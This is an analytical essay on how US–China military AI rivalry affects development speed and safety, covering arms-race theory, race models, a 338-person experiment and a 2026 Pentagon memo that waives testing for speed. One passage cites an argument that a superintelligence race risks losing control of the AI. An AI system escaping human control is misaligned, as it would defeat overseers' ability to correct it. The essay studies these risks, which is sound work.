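# Military rivalry and the pace of AI: when competition between adversaries makes development faster and less safe, and when friction slows it or makes it safer

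## What is a military AI race, and what could friction do to it?

A military AI race is a competition between hostile states to build artificial intelligence (AI) and put it to military use, in which each side moves faster than it otherwise would because it fears falling behind. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. Armed forces want AI for many jobs, including steering drones, picking out targets, sorting intelligence reports and planning repairs. Unlike a battleship or a missile, AI is a general-purpose technology, and most of the money invested in it is private and unrelated to weapons. That makes the competition harder to measure, and harder for any government to direct, than the naval and nuclear races of the last century.

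Many researchers claim that rivalry between armed forces speeds AI up and makes it less safe, because a government that fears its adversary's progress spends more, loosens its rules and fields systems before testing them properly. Others answer that rivalry also creates friction, some of which slows AI down or makes it safer. Friction here means anything short of an agreed ban that makes AI slower or costlier to develop or deploy. An adversary may withhold computer chips or threaten sabotage, a commander may refuse to rely on a machine he distrusts, and two frightened governments may see a benefit in agreeing on rules. Both claims can be true of different systems, or of different stages in the life of one system, so we need to work out when each holds.

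### Arms races and security dilemmas

An arms race is a competitive build-up in which each of two hostile states arms mainly because the other does. In 1979, the political scientist Michael D. Wallace defined it in measurable terms as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations" (quoted in Scharre (2021), *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*). The growth must come from military competition rather than domestic causes, and the two states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely entangled foreign and defence policies. Wallace considered real growth in military spending of 4 to 5% a year normal. In a race, it exceeds 10% and may reach 20 or 25%.

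Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, built an arms race index by multiplying the two states' smoothed growth rates in military spending, so a surge on one side alone gives a low value. He found that 23 of the 28 disputes preceded by a race escalated to war, compared with 3 of the 71 other disputes. Other scholars criticized both the index and his choice of disputes, as Sample (1997) recounts in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, so the figures are weak evidence that races cause wars, though they help explain why people disagree about what to call an arms race.

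The security dilemma is a broader idea that doesn't require abnormal spending. It arises when what one state does to protect itself makes another feel less safe and respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates it with Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. Germany built a powerful fleet of its own. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, then complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right, because the German fleet really was an instrument against Britain, but the British overlooked how their own navy looked to Germany.

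A footnote in the same article gives an example of this reasoning. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson, writing for the British army, considered whether Britain should extend a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but it would still be better off than if Russia had built alone. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. He did not list the case in which neither side built, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

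Much the same argument applies to automated weapons as to railways. Scharre quotes then US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work, who asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster, "even if they're bad". A state that responds by automating its own forces gives its adversary the same reason to automate further.

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends mostly on how badly a state would be hurt if the other side cheated. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other does. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country was secure enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while the programme's supporters thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. People who argue about AI divide in much the same way, over whether a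 lead could become a decisive advantage, one large enough to let a state impose its will on the others.

Arming is not always a mistake, either. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, credits Jervis with explaining how states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. But Scharre notes that Glaser also asked why making an adversary less secure should be bad in itself, since it may simply deter an attack. The harm comes when the adversary reacts and both sides end up poorer or less safe than they began.

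### Safety against performance

An AI race can leave the competitors less safe because of the safety-performance trade-off, which every weapons programme faces. This is the choice between a system that is more likely to win and one that is less likely to cause a disaster. Choosing the safer system usually means waiting longer for it, because the force does without the weapon during each month of trials.

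Engineers working on the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, planned 103 tests of an aerodynamic hazard that can make a rotor lose lift. Under schedule pressure they ran only 33, and in April 2000 the same hazard brought down an aircraft and killed 19 people. Scharre uses the case to warn about AI, but the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline and did not mention an adversary. Armed forces can evidently cut corners without a race, so the claim about rivalry has to be that it makes them more likely to do so. Scharre argues that armed forces would manage the risks of AI more or less satisfactorily if left to themselves, but that the wish to field it first may lead them to accept more accidents. In 2021 he had no military AI case to cite, so he relied on self-driving cars and airline autopilots, where he thought a rush to market may have played a part in accidents.

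Safety and performance sometimes go together. A weapon that fails in dust or under jamming is both unsafe and useless, and armed forces routinely accept extra weight or bulk to make equipment sturdier than its commercial equivalent. Soldiers also want systems they can trust. The trade-off between safety and performance is sharpest for failures that are rare or appear only against a real enemy, because a hurried commander can persuade himself that they will not happen.

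### Three competitions under one word

People use the word "race" for three different competitions, with different people in charge of each.

Armed forces and weapons makers run the competition to field autonomous weapons. In the United States its centre is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), the group tests systems alongside the companies that make them and gives those companies live feedback, while the army, navy and air force are to carry out many of the resulting programmes. For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise the group's budget from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that this was apparently the largest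 one-year increase for any defence programme or office. An official who presented the request said that drones now evolve in weeks, while defence production usually takes years.

Adopting AI across a whole armed force is less dramatic but probably affects more people. Defence ministries run it with commercial suppliers, and it covers intelligence reporting, maintenance, cyber operations and the computing they all need. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Officials there complain that different offices bought clusters of processors piecemeal and left them scattered.

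Private laboratories are competing to build the most capable general models, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lead in the United States, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A defence minister can order his own forces to test a weapon for another six months, but has to use laws, purchases and subsidies to influence a private laboratory. Military rivalry therefore affects the laboratories mostly indirectly, through arguments about regulation. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden developers with "European style regulations".

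The laboratories would compete even without an adversary abroad, because they want customers. Arbel and Tokson expect that commercial pressure would keep development going even if governments stopped talking about a race. If they are right, military rivalry can explain only part of the pace of general models, even if it explains all of the pace of drone programmes. The laboratories also keep their models in networked data centres, which are easier for spies to get into than a classified weapons facility.

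### Where friction comes from, and what it slows

Some friction comes from an adversary, which can deny chips and manufacturing equipment through export controls, keep its own methods secret, or sabotage a data centre. Other friction comes from a state's own institutions, through procurement rules, testing, legal review, budget fights and distrust of machines. An adversary that withholds chips is trying to weaken the other side, so any gain in safety is a by-product, whereas testing can improve safety directly because the engineers who hold up a drone are looking for faults.

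Friction can slow development (building more capable systems), slow deployment (putting them to use in the field), or make the systems safer. None of these effects guarantees another, but writers on the subject often treat them as one.

Replicator was a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. Defense One (2026) reports that by 2025 it was struggling because it lacked a permanent institutional home and steady funding, and because Congress was criticising its slow progress. The Pentagon dissolved it late that year and folded it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. This friction inside a state slowed deployment, but unsteady funding does not help anyone find faults in a drone.

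A single programme can be both slow and rushed. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's chief buyer later called "acquisition malpractice". Scharre concludes that a sluggish bureaucracy does not protect against poor testing and early fielding. Delay makes a system safer only if it falls at the stage when people are looking for defects.

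Legislators sometimes impose friction for that purpose. In January 2026, congressional appropriators backed the Pentagon's plan to buy weapons faster but warned against "rapid delivery of ineffective weapon systems", according to Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026). They also worried about deep cuts to the staff who manage the buying.

Friction may also redirect a competition. The administration wanted $54.6 billion for the autonomous warfare group, but the House committee's bill gave it $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drones if the extra money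 did not arrive. Under that plan, a tight budget would slow the conventional programmes first and might barely affect autonomous weapons.

### Is there a race at all?

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in 2021 that China and the United States were not in an AI arms race. They arguably met Wallace's tests of comparable strength and entangled policies, but not his test of spending. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", and thought that talk of an arms race could tempt states to skimp on testing.

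Military AI is no longer the small item that Scharre described. In April 2026 the Department of War requested $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy". More than half, $53.6 billion, is for a multi-year drone programme that includes defences against drones and a logistics network. The remaining $48.9 billion, about 3.4% of the department's total request, is for AI infrastructure and smaller AI projects. That percentage isn't directly comparable with the older one, which covers only research and development.

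The answer is less certain by Wallace's own measure, growth in total military spending. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the whole defence request at $1.5 trillion, 42% above 2026. The White House's *Rebuilding Our Military Fact Sheet* (2026) likens the increase to those just before the Second World War. Growth of 42% would easily exceed Wallace's threshold. But $350 billion of the request, including all of the $102.5 billion, depends on a separate bill that the Senate could pass by simple majority, and Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reports that this bill no longer appears able to pass. Without it, the total would rise by roughly 9% before inflation, which is below the threshold. Senators have offered to move part of the money into the ordinary budget, and MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in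 Defense Funding* lists an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group.

Even the full sum in one American budget would not establish an arms race, because Wallace smoothed growth over several years and required it of both states. Much of the increase would also go to munitions, minerals and barracks. Scharre's argument from small sums is much weaker now, but nobody has yet shown an AI arms race in Wallace's sense.

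Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, object to the word "race" on different grounds, arguing that AI has no finish line. Knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up tends to speed up its pursuers too. For example, OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips have lasted for decades, which they attribute to industrial capacity and know-how that no one can copy from a paper. They also doubt that an AI that improves itself could give its owner a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity.

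The lack of a finish line is a good reason to doubt promises of victory, but a weak objection to the idea of an arms race. Wallace's definition doesn't require a finish line, and the Anglo-German naval race had none. If leaks mean that each advance by the leader also speeds up the laggard, racing brings little lasting reward but makes AI as a whole arrive sooner, as people who fear the race have long argued.

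Many people in American government are sure they are in a race. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", the White House declared a contest for "global dominance". Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has said that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. Several of these speakers were arguing for lighter regulation, so their statements are weak evidence that the race can be won, though they are better evidence of how the speakers will act. Arbel and Tokson argue that belief in a race can produce one, because each side reads the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, whose department adopted a new AI strategy in January 2026, has already drawn a conclusion about safety from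 the race, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

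## When does competition lead a state to cut corners on safety?

Hegseth was weighing the danger of an adversary getting AI first against the danger of a system going wrong. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when a government facing both dangers would pick the less safe system. Their models leave out nearly everything about real armed forces, but they let a reader change one thing at a time, such as how hostile the two sides are or how much each knows about the other, and see whether the danger grows or shrinks.

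### A race that the highest score wins

Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so a less capable team can compensate by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score wins and switches on its AI. The probability of a disaster is then 1 minus the winner's safety level, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone.

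In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse it finds the other team's success than its own. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds the other team's success as bad as a disaster. Vice President Vance's warning about Chinese AI implies an enmity near 1. The model leaves out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to the other team's success.

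Suppose that two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, because that is the chance that its hurried AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard is indifferent between the two when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

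The leader chooses exactly this level because if it took more care, the laggard would cut its own safety enough to win, and if it took less, it would take an unnecessary risk. The laggard's safety is then (1 − e) times the leader's. If the gap is larger than e, the formula gives a number above 1, and the leader takes every precaution.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, the laggard takes no precautions, and the risk of disaster is 80%. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4, the laggard's rises to 0.2, and the risk falls to 60%. When enmity falls to 0.2, the risk disappears. The leader wins in all three cases and the laggard never turns on an AI, so all of the danger comes from the precautions the leader skips to keep the laggard from overtaking it.

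Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability mostly determines which team wins, but when µ is low, a team that skimps on safety can beat a much more capable one.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. If the teams know each other's capabilities, extra competitors shrink the gap between the two most capable teams, which averages a third of µ with two teams and a sixth of µ with five. If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, extra competitors give each team less reason to be careful. A team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and each of five evenly matched teams expects to win only a fifth of the time. With µ and e both at 1, the risk in this second case rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five.

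Contrary to the general rule, extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas imply that five teams become safer than two at a µ of about 3.8. A more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is consistent with the general rule. According to the summary in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

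### What each side knows about the other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives these average risks of disaster:

| Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
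|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. They can't tell whether being slightly more reckless would win them the race, so they take little risk. This result is of little practical use to a defence ministry, which knows at least roughly what its own engineers can do. Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption of ignorance in 2013 by arguing that AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

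The comparison between the last two columns matters more, because armed forces spend heavily on spying and secrecy. Knowing the other side's capability raises the risk in the two lower rows and reduces it in the second. Teams cut corners when they know they are weak if capabilities are secret, and when they can see a close competitor if capabilities are public. Which of these happens more often depends on the numbers, so secrecy is not always safer or always riskier in the model.

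### How much a small lead is worth

One assumption makes the Armstrong model unusually harsh. The highest score always wins, however small the margin, so two evenly matched teams with any enmity at all will give up every precaution. Research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the Armstrong model but let luck into it. Two states compete for a dangerous new military technology, and each state's performance is its capability minus its safety. A state's chance of winning is

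1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference in performance and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues. In between, a lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 98% at m = 20. Decisiveness in this sense is about who wins. It is separate from a decisive advantage, which is about how much the winner can do afterwards.

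The simplest case is two exactly matched states that know they are matched, so each has an even chance of winning. If one state lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times that amount, and each unit of extra chance is worth e times s. The expected loss is half the reduction in safety, because the state runs the extra risk only if it wins, which happens half the time. The gain equals the loss when s = 2/(m × e), again with a ceiling of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, both states take full precautions when m is 2, but their safety falls to 0.44 at m = 5 and 0.22 at m = 10. It falls because cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning more when m is higher, even though the states are just as hostile and evenly matched.

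Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness when capabilities are secret. When capabilities are public, they prove only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than one decided by chance, though in their simulations risk rises steeply with decisiveness and then levels off.

They then use decisiveness to determine when public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy. A state that learns its adversary's capability may find that it is far behind and compete less, or that the two are level, in which case both cut corners sharply. For the values they simulate (µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9), public knowledge is safer than secrecy below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. This is because two states that know they are in a close race respond strongly to changes in decisiveness. When decisiveness falls and luck plays a larger part, each gains less from cutting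 safety, and both quickly restore their precautions. Under secrecy, the winner is usually well ahead without knowing it, so a little more luck hardly alters its chances and it changes its behaviour slowly.

If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, openness helps early in the life of a technology, when nobody knows which approach will work, and hurts near the end, when both sides can see what remains to be done. They support this with the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in hostile countries were still publishing their results on fission. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States increased its spending on the project, which reached 0.4% of its economy by 1944. It went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.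 His colleagues had calculated that this was improbable but remained uneasy.

The history fits the model only in part. A footnote in the same article cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. The race that had justified those risks was over by then, so momentum or some other motive must explain them.

Their example of the dangers of secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States believed it was behind and hurried to catch up. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the United States kept building and had more than 1,000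 by 1965, and ignorance of Soviet weakness can't explain the build-up after 1961. The model is also about technology that fails, whereas the danger here was a larger arsenal.

### Why enmity never makes a race safer

In these models, enmity can only raise the risk or leave it unchanged, whereas most other factors can raise or lower it. Cutting corners makes a state more likely to win, but also makes disaster more likely if it does. Enmity doesn't change that added risk of disaster, but it makes the state mind losing more, which gives it more reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that as enmity rises, states choose equal or lower levels of safety, whether capabilities are unknown, private or public. The level stays the same only where enmity is too weak to tempt any state to cut corners, or where states have already given up all safety.

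Enmity in this sense includes how much is at stake as well as how much the rivals hate each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even bitter rivals are unlikely to take great risks over the next fighter jet or tank, because the loser of that race is only slightly worse off than the winner. If so, a government could be hostile to China and still have good reason to test a logistics program properly. Its leaders would feel the most pressure to skip tests on systems they think could decide a war.

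In the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster, but real competitors may each test dangerous prototypes during the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well, both states become less careful, because part of the benefit of each state's precautions now goes to its adversary. If neither state knows either side's capability, enmity is at its maximum, and the two states contribute equally to the risk, each chooses half the safety it would have chosen in the basic model, unless the model's upper limit of 1 on safety applies.

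Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, because democracies tend to take greater care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy is therefore less careful when it faces an autocracy than when it faces another democracy. This result follows from the assumption, and they don't test whether democracies are more careful with new technology.

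### States that can wait

So far each state has made a single choice, but a state can also wait until it understands a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state will instead deploy a risky technology before learning how to reduce the risks. In the model, a laggard that is moderately hostile or has little capability doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. A very hostile laggard that is close behind is willing to use it despite the risk, and in that case the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

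An example with invented numbers shows how a state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival. Suppose a weapon built in a hurry carries a 30% risk of disaster, one built patiently carries none, and enmity is 0.8, so an adversary's victory is worth 0.2.

A state far behind might raise its chance of winning from 2% to 10% by hurrying. Waiting is worth 0.22 to it and hurrying 0.20, so it waits. A capable laggard might raise its chance from 20% to 50%. Waiting is worth 0.36 and hurrying 0.42, so it hurries. A state level with its adversary might raise its chance from 50% to 65%, but it already has a good chance of winning safely. Waiting is worth 0.60 and hurrying 0.50, so it waits. If enmity drops to 0.5, the capable laggard waits too, because it minds its adversary's victory less.

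Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about close races. In their model, the risk is highest when the two sides are equal and always falls as the gap between them widens. The results differ because equals gain more from rushing in one model than in the other. If the highest score always wins and nobody can wait, a state level with its rival can turn an even chance into certain victory by cutting safety even slightly. A state that can wait and learn has a fair chance against an equal without taking that risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly say that, in an earlier version of the Stafford model, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

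Whether holding an adversary back makes AI safer depends on which of these models is closer to the truth. In the Armstrong model, a longer lead always gives the leader more room for precautions. In the Stafford model, a longer lead helps if the adversary is only moderately hostile or if the lead makes it give up, but an adversary kept just short of parity may be the most tempted to field a system it doesn't understand. The Stafford result seems more plausible for military systems, because armed forces do delay fielding weapons and a hostile government rarely accepts second place as final. However, no one has measured either effect in a real competition between armed forces, and the models don't establish how far behind an adversary must be before it gives up.

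### When safer technology invites more risk

Engineers can sometimes make a technology safer without making it perform worse. This may reduce the danger of a race by less than the full amount of the improvement because of risk compensation, which means taking more risks when each risky act becomes safer.

The research group Modeling Cooperation worked with Trager to build an interactive version of the safety-performance trade-off model. The group's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a hypothetical breakthrough that makes many AI systems safer at little cost and that everyone learns about. A developer could then field the same system as before at lower risk, or a more powerful one that used to be too dangerous. If its competitors choose the more powerful system, it will be under pressure to follow, and the competition can cancel the whole safety gain. People can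 also respond to seatbelts and bicycle helmets by taking more risks, although this usually cancels only part of the benefit.

At an enmity of 0.5, the capable laggard values waiting at 0.60 and deploying a hurried weapon with a 30% risk of disaster at only about 0.53, so it waits and nobody runs a risk. If researchers cut the hurried weapon's risk to 15%, the value of deploying it rises to 0.64. The laggard then deploys, and the actual risk rises from zero to 15%. If they cut the risk to 1%, the laggard would also deploy, but with little danger. At an enmity of 0.8, the laggard deploys even when the risk is 30%, so cutting it to 15% would halve the actual risk.

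Stafford and colleagues likewise state that when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those technologies safer. Modeling Cooperation adds that competitors who already operate at the limit of performance have nothing riskier to move to, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. Safety research is therefore most reliably helpful when competitors are already taking the greatest risks.

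It is less clear how often a complete reversal would happen. Modeling Cooperation considers it possible in the model but highly unlikely in practice, because it requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule for deciding the winner. A partial loss is much more plausible. A drone that can reliably tell a truck from an ambulance is safer on any one mission, but a commander may use it to justify missions he would have refused before. This is a reason to count the missions as well as the failures per mission, but a poor reason to withhold a safety method, since the models also contain many situations in which it helps.

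### An experiment with 338 people

None of these models shows how people actually behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online and paired them up to play companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

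Unsafe moves also earned more immediately. Two players who both chose Safe received 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe received 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player furthest ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But Unsafe moves raised the risk that the winner, though not the loser, would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. That risk was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

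The researchers analysed 338 participants. They had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would choose Safe more often than those facing 60%, and that a player's taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect the choices. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble was no useful guide to how they played. The group with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

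The payoffs may partly explain why a higher maximum made so little difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 units. Playing Unsafe once wins the race by half a step. Even at a maximum of 90%, that one move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the average payoff is about 99 units. But the opponent can make the same calculation, and if both players choose Unsafe in every round at that maximum, they average about 7 units each.

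After their main predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and the article's title comes from these exploratory results. In their main analysis, the strongest predictor of a player's move was the opponent's previous move. In the simpler version, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent played Unsafe as after the opponent played Safe. People who had opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

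The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, although the difference was not statistically significant. Only in the most detailed versions were players who were behind more likely to choose Unsafe, and this was when both players had just played Safe. That result was significant in one version (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just played Unsafe, being ahead was associated with more Unsafe play. The effect of being ahead or behind is also hard to separate from a player's general tendency to play Unsafe, because players usually get ahead by playing Unsafe.

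Even the finding about opponents depends on the method. In the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, a player's own last move was the strongest predictor of their next one, and people who had just played Unsafe tended to switch to Safe. The effect of the opponent's last move narrowly missed statistical significance. That analysis gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, which may absorb part of what otherwise looks like imitation. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their results as proof that one move causes the next.

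### Can a player at a screen stand for a state?

The experiment differs most from a military race in who bears the harm. Only the player who suffered a setback lost money, whereas in the models by Armstrong and by Emery-Xu, a disaster harms everyone. A government that counts only its own losses would take more risk when others share the damage. Gan makes this point about private laboratories, each of which bears only part of the risk that its speed adds. The experiment may therefore understate how reckless states would be.

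Rivals might also be more careful about provoking each other if an accident would damage both. In the experiment, an opponent's recklessness threatened only a player's prize. A government whose adversary is about to field an unreliable early-warning system has a direct interest in that system working properly. It might slow down if it thought the adversary would do the same, or it might offer help. The players couldn't make such an offer, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have.

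Private risk is the better description for some military systems. A drone that crashes on take-off or a maintenance program that misses a cracked blade mostly harms the force that bought it. The experiment's structure is fairly close to these cases, although its stakes were tiny. It is a poor match for systems that could start a war by mistake or spread beyond the control of the state that released them.

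Players could also see every move their opponents made and how much risk each opponent had built up, whereas armed forces see very little of each other's testing. If people respond to recklessness with recklessness, a government will be responding to its own estimate of what the adversary is doing, and that estimate can be badly wrong, as the American estimate of Soviet missiles was. A state might therefore cut corners to match an adversary that is being careful, which couldn't happen in the game.

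Finally, a state doesn't decide as one person does. Committees, lawyers and engineers can overrule a frightened minister, or share his fear and reinforce it. The volunteers in the experiment had two minutes for each decision and played against an anonymous stranger whom they had no reason to hate. They still chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when the maximum risk was 90%. This makes it easier to believe that competition alone can make people less cautious, but it doesn't let us estimate how large the effect would be in a defence ministry.

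### One prize, one finish and a fixed trade-off

The basic models share assumptions that fit a race to build one all-powerful machine better than they fit most of what armed forces buy.

The models assume a single prize that goes entirely to the winner. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify a similar premise in the case for racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The premise is that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that this also makes the race extremely dangerous, because it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. Most military AI offers much smaller prizes. A country whose navy gets a better sonar classifier a year late is at a disadvantage, but it still has a navy and may be ahead in something else. In the models' terms, enmity is low for such systems, so states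 should take few risks with them. If armed forces rush them anyway, it may be because their leaders treat every system as part of one race, or because of budget deadlines like the one behind the shortened V-22 tests.

These models also assume that the race has a single finish. In the Armstrong model, the winner switches on its AI, and either everything works or everyone suffers. Armed forces instead field one version of a system after another and can learn from small failures in between. A state that is behind has less reason to gamble now if it expects another chance next year. But in a competition without a finish, no state reaches a point where it has won and can restore its precautions. If Arbel and Tokson are right that AI has no finish line, a desperate sprint is less likely, but states could still steadily neglect testing, which these models were not built to describe.

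The last assumption is that each unit of safety reduces performance by a fixed amount. That may be true of a week of extra trials, but not of resistance to jamming, which improves both safety and performance. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the methods engineers still use to judge the risk of defence systems to the nuclear arms race, when the United States developed them while trying to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. It argues that abandoning those methods for the sake of an AI race with China reduces security as well as safety. Where that is true of a weapon, a government that skips the tests ends up with a worse one and no advantage to offset the danger.

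## What harm does military competition over AI do?

In the models, a state cuts corners when it considers losing worse than an accident. American officials have now put a similar preference in writing. The orders in Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 show which safeguards he is prepared to give up for speed (Department of War, 2026). They don't show to what extent China is the reason, or whether the haste has hurt anyone yet.

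### Orders to move faster

Hegseth calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". He started seven "pace-setting projects". Each has a single leader, who must report progress every month and give users a first version within six months. One project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for managing battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Another, GenAI.mil, gives commercial AI models to the department's three million soldiers and civilians.

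Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he told officials to make this a primary criterion when they buy models. He also wants them to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute, including the department's own rules. His list of "blockers" includes contracting, hiring, test and evaluation (the trials that show whether a system works and fails safely), and the security approval a system needs before it can run on a military network.

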